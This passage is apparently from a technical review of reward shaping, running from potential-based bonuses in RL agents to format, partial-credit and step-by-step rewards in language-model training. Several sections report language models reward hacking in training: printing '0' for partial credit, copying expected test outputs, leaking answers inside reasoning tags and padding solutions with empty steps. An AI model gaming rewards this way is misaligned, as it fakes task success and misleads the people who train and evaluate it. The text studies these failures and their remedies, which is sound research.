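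In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) also aimed to keep a bonus only where it helps. Their method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), starts from the constraint that the policy trained with the bonus must earn as much task reward as the best policy trained without it. If a program met that constraint, the bonus would not lower its task reward.

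Checking the constraint requires the best possible task return, which is what the program is trying to find. EIPO therefore trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its current return as a substitute. The first policy trains on

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus.

EIPO raises α, which gives the task reward more weight, when this policy earns less task reward than the second one, and lowers α when it earns more. The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each also learns from what the other collects. Learning from the other's experience works only if the two policies stay fairly similar.

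The effect appears in a small navigation task where a goal at the top of the map gives a reward of 1 for every step the program spends there. Dots in a corridor at the bottom change position each episode, so they never become familiar. Programs with the RND bonus explored the corridor and did worse than programs with no bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its α fell while the program was exploring and rose after it had found the goal.

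Chen and colleagues then trained programs on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated how often a run of one method would outscore a run of another. RND had a 49% chance of beating the task reward alone, and EIPO had a 65% chance. EIPO also beat RND in a selection of games for which they had tuned RND's weight individually.

A bonus that faded on a fixed schedule did better than plain RND across the Atari games, unlike PIES in Montezuma's Revenge. In the games where RND helped, the two scored about the same. Fading a bonus is therefore not always harmful, but the right schedule depends on the game. EIPO had a 59% chance of beating the faded bonus. In Carnival, EIPO's α fell late in training, just as the score jumped. A fixed schedule would have reduced the bonus at that point.

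Forbes and colleagues point out that EIPO still has no guarantee. If neither policy has found any task reward, both returns are zero and the constraint appears to hold, however much time the program spends watching a noisy TV. If the second policy is stuck at a low score, matching it doesn't show that the bonus is harmless. The starting value of α and the size of its adjustments may also need tuning for each kind of bonus. In early tests, EIPO's gains were less consistent with Pathak and colleagues' curiosity bonus than with RND.

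### A constant that shouldn't matter

A potential-based bonus can fail even when it ranks every state correctly. Adding the same number to the potential of every state except the final ones leaves both the optimal policy and the ranking of states unchanged, but it can decide whether a learner succeeds. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why by looking at a learner's first update. If all its estimates start at Q₀, it raises its estimate for an action only when

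task reward + bonus > (1 − γ)Q₀.

This is why the bonus of 0.3 for standing still in the corridor could trap a learner whose estimates started at zero. Adding 3 to each potential except the goal's fixes this, because standing still at the start then earns 0, while the first two steps towards the goal earn 0.9 and 0.8.

The last step then becomes the problem, because the square next to the goal now has a potential of 2 and the goal must keep a potential of 0. Entering the goal gives a task reward of 1 and a bonus of −2, for a total of −1. This is still the best action in the long run, but a new learner is penalized the first time it reaches the goal.

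Dividing the shifted potentials by 4 solves both problems in this small example. The three steps to the goal then earn 0.225, 0.2 and 0.5, and standing still never earns a positive bonus. Müller and Kudenko show that such adjustments are limited. When the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other move gives 0, the potentials must all lie within a range of 1 if the first updates are to favour the goal and discourage other endings.

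The effect was large in their experiments. On a 25-by-25 grid, they used the true optimal value of each state as its potential, which is the ideal choice in theory. A learner whose estimates started at 0 soon found the route, and one that started at 0.01 did even better. Learners that started at −1 or 1 hadn't settled on the route after 100,000 steps. By Wiewiora's equivalence, adding a constant to every starting estimate has the same effect as adding it to the potential.

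The next experiments used potentials based on distance, with three starting estimates and several shifts. When only the goal gave a reward, only the shift that matched the starting estimate led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. With the other shifts, performance didn't improve, although the potential still pointed to the goal from every square.

The results were less reliable when each move gave a reward of −1. With γ = 0.95 and estimates starting at zero, the matching shift lowers every potential by 20, except in final states. This adds 20 to the bonus for any move that ends an episode, even if it ends only because time has run out. Some programs therefore learned to return to the square where time had run out before. Following the theory caused this behaviour, because the episodic theorem requires the potential to be zero at a time limit. Runs with this shift either succeeded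 very quickly or failed completely.

The constant also mattered for neural networks. In Mountain Car, where each move carries a penalty of 1, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential and shifted it by several constants, with ten runs for each. Programs reliably reached the goal only with no shift and with the shift that cancelled the penalty for each move, which gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where a program earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, shifts that added to this reward left performance near zero. The unshifted bonus and shifts in the other direction did better than no bonus.

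### Teaching a humanoid to run

For a robot, the main benefit of the potential form may be easier tuning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smooth movement and avoiding falls. They added bonuses for an upright body, a height of 0.60 metres and symmetrical legs. One version gave these bonuses directly at every step, and another used them as potentials and rewarded changes in their values. They trained each version ten times, along with a version without the added bonuses.

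All three reached similar performance on the basic reward. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and scored slightly higher, but its results varied less between runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct bonuses and 2.025 for no bonuses.

Jeon and colleagues then changed the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its original value. The potential-based version was far less sensitive to these changes. Large direct bonuses made the robot run worse in order to satisfy them, especially the bonus for an upright body, because a runner naturally leans and sways. Even at the original weights, the directly rewarded robot kept an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly the target, while the potential-based one settled at 0.639.

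The direct bonuses were still useful. Without bonuses, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Both kinds of bonus corrected this, and the robot with direct bonuses followed the commanded speed most closely.

The successful potential-based version also broke the theorem's conditions. Jeon and colleagues found that the usual formula made learning unstable, so they left γ out of the bonus while still training with γ = 0.99. The change amounts to a small direct bonus, because

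Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s').

The part in brackets is the safe bonus. The rest adds 1% of the new state's potential to the robot's reward on every step. This extra reward can change the optimal policy, but it is small at ordinary weights, which may be why changing the weights affected the robot so little even without an exact guarantee.

### What a guarantee for finite training looks like

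A guarantee for finite training has to apply to a specific learning algorithm and limit how badly it can do within a given amount of experience. Researchers often measure this as *regret*, the total shortfall from optimal play over all the episodes so far. If regret grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of episodes, the average shortfall per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

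Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, prove a bound of this kind for an algorithm called UCBVI-Shaped. The designer supplies a rough guess at the optimal value of each state and a factor c large enough that the true value never exceeds c times the guess. The algorithm makes the novelty bonus larger in states where the guess is high, and caps its estimate of each state's value at c times the guess.

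The limit on the estimates lets the program rule out parts of the task without exploring them. Suppose c = 2, and an action that earns no immediate reward leads to a state with a guessed value of 0.2. That action can't be worth more than 0.4. If another action is really worth 0.5, the program will drop the first one after enough visits, along with every state it could reach only that way. The number of visits needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two values, here 0.1, so halving the gap would require about four times as many visits.

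For large T, the main part of the regret bound is proportional to the square root of the number of states the guess does not rule out, so ruling out half the states cuts this part by about 29%. The bound also shrinks when c times the largest guess is small compared with the length of an episode. A poor guess needs a larger c, which weakens the result. By contrast, the 1999 theorem holds for any potential because it doesn't cover learning speed.

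In simulated mazes, the algorithm had less regret with shaping than without it. Shaping helped most when the program started in the middle of a long corridor and could rule out the half that led away from the goal, and much less when there was only one way to go. Gupta and colleagues made the guesses for these tests by multiplying the true optimal values by random factors, so the simulations don't show how well the method works with a designer's own guesses. The designer doesn't have to know c in advance, since a version that learned it during training did about as well unless c was large.

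This guarantee applies to one algorithm, which changes its novelty bonus and value estimates directly, in tasks small enough for a table of states. It does not cover potential-based bonuses in general. Montezuma's Revenge has far too many possible screen images for such a table.

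## Format and partial-credit rewards in language-model training

The programs in the last section collected rewards after each move, but a language model usually gets one score for a whole answer, after the last token. It therefore can't collect the same bonus over and over, as the boat did. Added rewards can still misdirect training, mostly for the same reason as in the last section. The policy that earns the most reward is a good one, but training doesn't reach it.

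### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Suppose the prompt is a maths problem. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a checking program finds the answer in the text and compares it with the known solution. A match scores 1 and anything else scores 0. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / spread,

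where the spread is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are right, the average is 0.25 and the spread is 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

The update then makes every token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) used a version of this method with 32 answers per group to teach models unfamiliar programming languages. A limit on each token's change in probability stops any one update from changing the model too much. All the tokens in an answer share one advantage, so a good step in a wrong answer also becomes less likely, which is one reason to score steps separately.

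### Why a format reward can't be potential-based

If a designer pays a language model a potential-based bonus on every token, with γ at its usual value of 1, the bonuses for a finished answer add up to

Φ(finished answer) − Φ(prompt).

The episode ends with the answer, so the guarantee requires Φ(finished answer) to be zero. The shaping terms then add up to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer to that prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels this constant, so a potential-based term neither helps nor harms training when GRPO scores whole answers.

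A format reward is useful only because it gives some answers a higher reward than others, so it can't have the safe form. Giving 0.1 for a well-formatted answer is equivalent to setting the potential of well-formatted final states to 0.1. This is the same mistake as the nonzero potentials at exits in the section on the 1999 theorem.

The mistake could make the wrong one of those exits score best, but it doesn't make a wrong answer score best here. With a format bonus of 0.1, a right answer scores 1.1 in the required format and 1 otherwise, while a wrong answer scores 0.1 in the required format and 0 otherwise. A model that always gives right, well-formatted answers is therefore optimal with or without the bonus. This would be true even if the bonus were 10, because a right, well-formatted answer would score 11 and a wrong one at most 10. It does require that a right answer can also have the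 required format.

The designer can't find the fault by checking which answer scores highest, because the fault appears on prompts where the model hardly ever produces that answer.

### Eight wrong answers

Suppose all eight answers in a group for a hard problem are wrong, but four have the right format. With a format bonus of 0.1, the average reward is 0.05. Every reward is 0.05 away from the average, so the standard deviation is also 0.05, and the advantages are +1 for the well-formatted answers and −1 for the others.

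Cutting the bonus to 0.001 as a precaution would not help in this group, because the average and the spread would both drop to 0.0005 and the advantages would still be +1 and −1. Software usually adds a tiny constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, but the constant matters only when the bonus is about as small.

The weight matters once the group contains a right answer. The table shows the advantages when one of the eight answers is right and well formatted, three are wrong but well formatted, and four are wrong and badly formatted.

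| Answer | Bonus of 0.1 | Bonus of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | +2.62 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, well formatted | −0.21 | −0.38 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | −0.50 | −0.38 |

When a group contains a right answer, the reward for correctness dominates, and a small format bonus hardly matters. The bonus's effect therefore depends on how often every answer in a group is wrong. With groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time if the model solves the problem 5% of the time, and 92% of the time if it solves it 1% of the time, so on the hardest problems the model trains almost entirely on format.

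That isn't always a serious problem, because once every answer has the right format, the bonus is the same for all of them and GRPO cancels it. The damage depends on what else the well-formatted answers have in common. If short guesses have the right format more often than long attempts do, the model will learn to guess.

Other work confirms the effect of dividing by the spread. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares all-or-nothing rewards with fractional ones in groups of eight. With rewards of 0 and 1, the spread can vary only between 0.33 and 0.5 unless all the answers score the same, so dividing by it changes little. The fractional reward was the share of 40 people who had named a recommended item.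 With this reward, an item named by one person could get the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run with the fractional reward broke down after about 850 steps. Another, with a different model and a control on length, remained stable, so the breakdown is a worst case.

The obvious remedy is to stop dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the group of eight wrong answers, the advantages would then be ±0.05 for a bonus of 0.1 and ±0.0005 for a bonus of 0.001, so they would again scale with the size of the bonus. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved results when rewards were dense and noisy, and made little difference when they were sparse and reliable.

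Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards, a bonus that the designer wants the model to learn may be too weak. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model got the format right 76.33% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.

*GDPO* proposes calculating a separate advantage for each reward and then adding them up. In the formula given in *Decomposer* (2026), the designer's weights multiply the advantages, and a final step rescales them across the whole batch of prompts. In the group of eight wrong answers, a format weight of 0.001 would then give advantages of ±0.001 before the rescaling, against 2.65 for a lone right answer to another prompt in the batch. But if no prompt in the batch has a right answer, the rescaling brings the format advantages back up to full size.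 GDPO raised correct formatting to 80.66% in the tool-calling test, but *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the source of the stalled SWE-bench run in the first section, lists it among the ideas that failed.

### A program that prints "0"

Partial credit can cause trouble even without the division. Suppose a model is learning to write programs in an unfamiliar language. A program that passes all the tests earns 1, and one that runs without an error but gives the wrong output earns 0.2. When the model makes an honest attempt, the program is right 5% of the time, runs but fails 55% of the time and crashes otherwise. An honest attempt is therefore worth

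0.05 × 1 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.16.

A program that ignores the problem and prints "0" always runs, so it earns 0.20.

Printing "0" can beat honest attempts only because those attempts sometimes crash. If they never crashed, they would earn at least 0.2 every time and sometimes 1. Partial credit for running is therefore most dangerous when the model barely knows the language, which is also when the designer is most tempted to offer it.

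In this example, honest attempts again earn more reward on average if the partial reward is below 0.11. GRPO weakens that protection, as described above, because in a group with no correct program, programs that run get a positive advantage and those that crash get a negative one, however small the partial reward. At a success rate of 5%, 19% of groups of 32 contain no correct program. At 0.09%, the rate for one model in *Agnostics* before training, 97% contain none.

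Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested this reward of 0.2. They trained Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to write Lua, once with an all-or-nothing reward and twice with partial credit. The scores count only programs that passed every test.

| Training reward | LiveCodeBench problems | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 23.00% | 24.76% |
| Partial credit, run 1 | 18.57% | 13.33% |
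| Partial credit, run 2 | 20.16% | 15.62% |

During training, the reward from partial credit rose faster than the reward from correct programs. The models often announced a "draft" answer and then wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0" every time. Rewarding programs for passing only the tests shown in the prompt also went wrong, because the models copied the expected outputs into their code.

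The behaviour is clear, but the size of the loss is less certain. Two more all-or-nothing runs with the same settings scored 19.87% and 21.58% on LiveCodeBench, so the partial-credit runs are close to the normal range on that benchmark. The drop on the Codeforces problems is much larger, but it comes from comparing two runs with one on only 105 problems.

Partial credit worked in *T1*, the Terminal-Bench experiment in the first section, but there the model had to do some of the work to get it, whereas a program that prints "0" does none. Whether the model has to do some of the work is probably a better guide to whether partial credit will help than the size of the reward.

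### When half-right answers get in the way

Even partial credit for real progress can slow a model down. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain why with a simplified model of training. Each possible answer has a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. In the simplest version, an answer's logit grows at the rate

probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward).

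Suppose a model gives a particular half-right answer 30% of the time and the fully right answer 1% of the time. The right answer gets a reward of 1, and all other answers except the half-right one get 0. If the half-right answer gets 0.5, the average reward is 0.16. The half-right answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102, and the right answer's at 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084. The half-right answer's logit grows about twelve times as fast because the model gives that answer so much more often. If the half-right answer gets 0 instead, its logit shrinks, the average reward falls to 0.01, and the right answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.0099.

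Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall for a long time in the first case. If the right answer starts out rare enough, its probability falls while the mediocre answer takes over, and once the model gives the mediocre answer almost every time, it has very little left to learn from. The delay can be arbitrarily long if the right answer is rare enough at the start. The proof alone doesn't show that this matters in practice. If p is the starting probability of the right answer, the proved times grow like 1/p without the mediocre answer and at least like 1/p^(14/13) with it. Ignoring constants, the second is ten times the first only when p is 10⁻¹³. The simulations are more persuasive because they show the stall directly, and it lasts longer as the right answer gets rarer.

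This leads to an unusual way of sorting reward errors, by their effect on training instead of their size:

- Harmful errors include a high reward for a bad answer, which can cause reward hacking, and a middling reward for a common bad answer, which can cause a stall.
- Benign errors have little effect, either because the answer still scores below the average or because the model hardly ever gives it.
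- A beneficial error gives a low reward to a mediocre answer that the model gives too often. In one simulation, an answer that deserved 0.8 received −1, and training reached the best answer sooner.

The last case is almost the reverse of policy invariance. Shang and colleagues point out that a reward error can help even if it changes the ranking of policies, and can slow training even if it preserves the ranking. A reward of 0.5 for a half-right answer keeps all answers in the right order, so a designer who checked only the order would find nothing wrong with it.

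The theory covers one prompt, a simple kind of model and exact updates, so Shang and colleagues also used GRPO to train a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They added two constraints to each of a set of ordinary prompts, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model could already meet one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easy one, while it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the two constraints were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work.

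Learning the easy constraint first may keep the model from learning the hard one afterwards. The theory suggests that by the time every answer meets the easy constraint, the model may have almost stopped producing answers that meet the hard one. GRPO would then give full strength to any difference on the hard constraint, but the groups would contain no answers that meet it.

Some unequal pairs were exceptions, because the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit and failed with the all-or-nothing reward. The starting probabilities are therefore a useful warning sign, but they aren't enough to decide which reward to use.

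### The pull of an easy format

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, give a formula for when a format reward takes over. Suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong but well-formatted one earns b, and anything else earns c. They show that the update to the model's reasoning has two parts:

- a pull towards reasoning that leads to right answers, with weight (a − b) × the probability of a right answer;
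- a pull towards reasoning that leads to well-formatted answers, with weight (b − c) × the probability of a well-formatted one.

Suppose the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, and the model solves a hard problem 1% of the time but formats its answer properly 90% of the time. The first weight is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, and the second is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, ten times as large. Zhou and colleagues therefore expect models to exploit the format reward when the problem is hard and the format is easy.

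Making the score for a well-formatted wrong answer negative doesn't fix this by itself, because only the differences between the three rewards matter in the formula. With rewards of 1, −0.1 and −1, a wrong answer always loses points, but the weights become 0.011 for correctness and 0.81 for format, which is 74 times as large.

The strength of each pull depends on how much its reward varies between lines of reasoning, as well as on its weight. If every line of reasoning leads to a well-formatted answer equally often, the format reward's pull is zero whatever its weight. The format reward is a distraction only if some ways of reasoning, or of avoiding reasoning, produce well-formatted answers more reliably than others.

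Zhou and colleagues suggest dividing each part of the reward by how often the model earns it, which would bring the weights in the first example to 0.9 and 0.1. The designer would have to estimate those frequencies from sampled answers. If none of the sampled answers were right, the estimated frequency of right answers would be zero, and the designer couldn't divide by it. Their experiments test a different training method, so this remedy has been derived but not tested.

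In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025) told small models to answer medical questions with their reasoning inside one pair of tags and their choice of answer inside another. They describe two format exploits that an earlier project, Med-RLVR, had also reported. In one, the model used the reasoning section only to state the answer, such as that ketotifen eye drops were the best treatment. In the other, it put its reasoning outside the tags.

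They added a penalty for each trick. One compared the reasoning section with a list of phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the other counted the words before the opening tag. They trained on 1,000 exam questions and tested on 200 similar ones and 200 from another source.

| Model and training | Accuracy, similar questions | Violations, similar questions | Violations, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
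| Qwen, untrained | 10% | 60% | 57% |
| Qwen, no penalties | 34% | 23% | 45% |
| Qwen, with penalties | 40% | 5% | 20% |
| Llama, untrained | 41% | 3% | 30% |
| Llama, no penalties | 41% | 11% | 32% |
| Llama, with penalties | 42% | 6% | 36% |

The penalties seem to have helped Qwen a good deal. For Llama, they roughly halved violations on familiar questions but did not help on the others. The Qwen result is tentative because the reported spreads are very wide (23%, with a margin of 42 points).

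The violation rate has two further problems. Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured it with the same kinds of rule they used in training, so a model that learned to leak the answer in words not on the list would appear to have stopped leaking it. Also, the Qwen model that had not been trained on this reward broke the rules most often, so some of what the paper calls hacking must be ordinary failure to follow instructions.

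### Paying for form only when the answer is right

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, popularised training with rule-based rewards. For R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek added a reward for a correct answer to a reward for putting the reasoning between the required tags. Many projects copied this design.

The main alternative is *gating*, which makes one reward depend on another. Under the mildest form, the model earns the format bonus only if the answer is right. A stricter form multiplies the two rewards, so a right answer in the wrong format also earns nothing.

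| Answer | Added | Bonus only if right | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Right, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both kinds of gate remove the problem in the two worked examples. Eight wrong answers all score 0, so differences in format no longer affect their rewards. A program that prints "0" scores 0, while an honest attempt still scores 0.05.

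A gated bonus can also help when the model already succeeds. In *VideoGym* (2026), a model searches long videos to answer questions and earns a bonus for finding relevant evidence only if its final answer is right. When every answer in a group is right, the bonus can still make their rewards differ, which gives GRPO a training signal. Dividing by the spread of the rewards will magnify small differences here too, but only between right answers.

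Few papers directly compare adding rewards with multiplying them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combined a test of correctness with a second network's judgement of whether an answer looked like human work. The choice between adding and multiplying made little difference when the task was fixing bugs. It mattered much more on a coding version of Countdown, a number puzzle, where the model could easily learn to fool the test but the second network could easily spot the trick. A fake solution kept its points for passing the test when the two rewards were added, but lost them when they were multiplied. The extra reward protected the test of correctness in this experiment, whereas the test usually protects the extra reward, so the result supports multiplying in general more than it supports making a format bonus depend on correctness.

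*ToolRLA* (2026) multiplied the parts of its correctness score, so choosing the wrong tool made the score zero however good the other parts were. It reports a gain of 7 percentage points over adding the parts.

Current designs differ in how they reward format. *StructReward* (2026) rewards correct reasoning steps only when the final answer is right, but still adds 0.10 for format regardless. Within a group of wrong answers, rewards would then differ only because of format, as in the first worked example. Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, gave no credit without the required output format and multiplied the reward by a factor for reasoning in Cantonese. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science students, multiplies accuracy by a format score because the model had begun to give right answers without explaining them, and its designers want the explanation too. These are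 all fairly small projects, so they are weak evidence of what the largest companies do.

*SpatialCORE* (2026) gives wrong answers only part of the credit for locating objects in an image. Dividing rewards by their spread to compute advantages can undo this reduction. If eight wrong answers differ only in this credit, cutting all of it to a tenth also cuts the spread to a tenth, which leaves their advantages unchanged.

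### The cost when right answers are rare

With a gate, GRPO again learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) notes that the advantage isn't defined when the spread of rewards is 0. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers.

The few groups that contain a right answer don't make up for the groups without one. The same paper shows that GRPO severely underestimates the advantage of a right answer on a very hard prompt. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a right answer is about 9.9 standard deviations above the true average, but GRPO gives it an advantage of only 2.65 in a group of eight with one success. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) shows that GRPO gives a question with success rate p an overall weight of √(p(1 − p)), so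 a question at 1% gets about a fifth of the weight of one at 50%.

The stricter gate can also make rewards very rare, which is the best argument for a format bonus. Suppose a model can solve 20% of the problems but uses the required tags only 1% of the time. If the two are independent, only 0.2% of its answers earn a reward, and 98% of groups of eight answers contain no reward. A format bonus could quickly teach the model to use the tags, so that the checker could recognize the right answers it can already produce. Only 17% of groups would then have no right answer, and the designer could remove the bonus.

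A format bonus can't give a model an ability it lacks. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a training stage in which another language model scored a small model's answers. This training made the answers cleaner and more uniform, but it raised the small model's score on a set of school maths problems by only 0.98 points.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues avoided the choice by asking for code in the Markdown blocks that their models produced by default. They used no format reward, so any rise in reward had to come from better programs. For OCaml and Fortran, two of the least familiar languages, they also added advice about common mistakes to the prompt.

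Their Fortran run shows that an all-or-nothing reward can work even when a model rarely succeeds at first. Before training, 0.09% of the model's programs were correct, or 158 in as many attempts as the training run would make, so at most 3% of the groups could have contained a correct one. The rewards were zero for the first several steps, but the model still learned. Over the whole run, 6.64% of its programs were correct, and its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from about 0 to 15%. Two smaller models from the same project didn't improve at all with this reward, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

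Verma recommends starting with supervised training on examples, using partial credit if the reward is stuck at zero, and gating the reward on correctness once the model starts to exploit the extra terms. Detecting that exploitation requires measuring correctness separately from the reward. In one of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

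## Step-by-step rewards for reasoning

A *process reward model* is a second network that reads a language model's partial solution after each step and scores, usually between 0 and 1, whether the steps so far are correct. Training can then favour good steps even when the final answer is wrong, but the language model can also collect the scores repeatedly, as the boat did with its targets.

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each harmless step scores 0.9. A correct solution in five steps earns 4.5 + 1 = 5.5. A model that restates the question ten times and then answers wrongly earns 9. If the step scores are given a weight of 0.1, the model can still beat the correct solution, but it needs seventeen restatements instead of seven.

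### Steps that say nothing

This happened in practice when Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems for *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024). They gave a right answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. The model learned to write large numbers of short, empty steps, and eventually steps of a single word or an emoji. One such solution received a total reward of 146. Its last few steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but every score was positive, so each extra step raised the total.

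The way the training data was labelled helps explain why empty steps can score well. A larger model tried eight times to finish the problem from each step of a sample solution, and the step was labelled correct if any attempt reached the right answer. If each attempt from a given step has a 30% chance of success, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the eight succeeds. Adding a line that reads "Step done" barely changes those odds, so the empty line usually gets the same label as the step before it.

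The table gives accuracy on the MATH benchmark, both when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples. *Clip* and *Delta* are the two remedies Gao and colleagues proposed.

| Training reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Right answers only | 30.58% | 27.05% |
| Plus a learned score for the whole answer | 30.57% | 27.12% |
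| Plus step scores (first pass through the data) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Training with raw step scores as rewards left the model worse than before. Two simpler remedies, penalizing each step and dividing the scores by the number of steps, were unreliable. In tests on artificially padded solutions, each could still give some kinds of padded solutions a higher reward than the originals.

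### What Clip and Delta guarantee

Clip subtracts a threshold η from each step's score and replaces any positive result with zero. With η = 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.2 gets −0.7. Padding can no longer raise the total, but a long solution made of useful steps can now get less reward than a short guess. Ten useful steps that score 0.7 each get −2 in total, while a one-line guess that scores 0.9 gets 0. If a right answer adds only 1, a guess that is right 10% of the time gets more reward on average than a ten-step solution that is always right.

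Delta pays for the difference between neighbouring scores. If r₁, r₂ and so on are the scores and the solution has K steps, step k earns rₖ − rₖ₊₁, the second-to-last step earns its own score, and the last step earns only the reward for a right answer. For a four-step solution whose first three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the payments are

(0.9 − 0.8) + (0.8 − 0.6) + 0.6 = 0.9.

The sum telescopes to r₁, the score of the first step, however many steps follow. The total is therefore bounded.

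Delta is not policy invariant, because the model chooses its first step and that step's score, r₁, stays in the total reward. Delta sets the potential Φ to minus the score and gives the finished answer a potential of zero, as the guarantee requires, but it leaves out the bonus for moving from the prompt to the first step, which would have cancelled r₁. As a result, an opening that scores 0.95 and leads to a right answer 40% of the time earns 0.95 + 5 × 0.40 = 2.95 on average, while one that scores 0.5 and succeeds 45% of the time earns 2.75.

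The training update departs further from invariance. It credits each step with the rewards from that step onwards, but the reward for step k depends on the score of step k + 1, which the model hasn't written yet. The deduction that matches step k + 1's score falls on step k, so the update leaves it out when it credits step k + 1. Gao and colleagues show in an appendix that the credit for every step except the last is the step's own score plus the reward for a right answer.

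Suppose that halfway through a solution, a useful step scores 0.7 and leads to a right answer 50% of the time, while a restatement scores 0.95 and leads to a right answer 47% of the time. The useful step gets a credit of 3.2 and the restatement gets 3.3, so training favours the restatement. Delta does stop the scores from accumulating, since no step gets credit for the restatements that come after it.

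A fully potential-based version would give every possible next step the same expected bonus, so it could only change how noisy training is. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one process reward model as a reward and as a baseline, in a pilot with three runs of each kind. When they used its scores as the reward, accuracy fell to 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for GRPO with a reward for right answers only, and adding that reward back didn't help. When they used the scores only as a baseline, subtracting an amount that depended on the solution so far and not on the next step, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of ordinary GRPO.

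Clip and Delta together produced small gains. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, the combination changed accuracy on MATH by −0.4 to +0.9 points compared with rewarding right answers alone, or by +0.4 to +1.8 points with sampling. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Paying for progress

A restatement can be correct without helping to solve the problem. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) therefore reward each step by how much it changes the chance of reaching a right answer. If a step raises that chance from 0.3 to 0.5, it earns 0.2. A restatement that leaves it at 0.3 earns nothing, and a mistake that lowers it to 0.1 loses 0.2.

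To measure that chance, a model has to finish the solution. Setlur and colleagues call this model the *prover*. If the model being trained is its own prover, the expected update is the same as from rewarding right answers alone, because the standard algorithm already compares each action with the average. A prover that always succeeds or always fails, whatever steps came before, also gives no guidance, because no step changes its chance of success.

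One option between these extremes is a prover that makes K attempts with the original model and keeps the best. Suppose a step raises the model's chance of solving the problem from 0.1 to 0.2. With K = 4, the prover's chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59, so the reward for the step is 0.25. With K = 32, the prover's chance rises from 0.97 to just under 1, so the reward is 0.03. Setlur and colleagues found that values of K above 1 but not too large worked best, and that a prover weaker than the model could still improve it.

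Progress looks like a potential-based bonus with Φ equal to the prover's chance of success and γ = 1. Added up over a whole answer, it comes to

(1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) − (the prover's chance at the start).

Adding the full sum of step rewards with weight α leaves the optimal policies unchanged, even though the finished answer's potential isn't zero, as the safe form requires. The sum equals the answer's correctness minus the chance of success at the start, which is the same for every answer. Adding it therefore only multiplies the task reward by 1 + α and shifts it by a constant.

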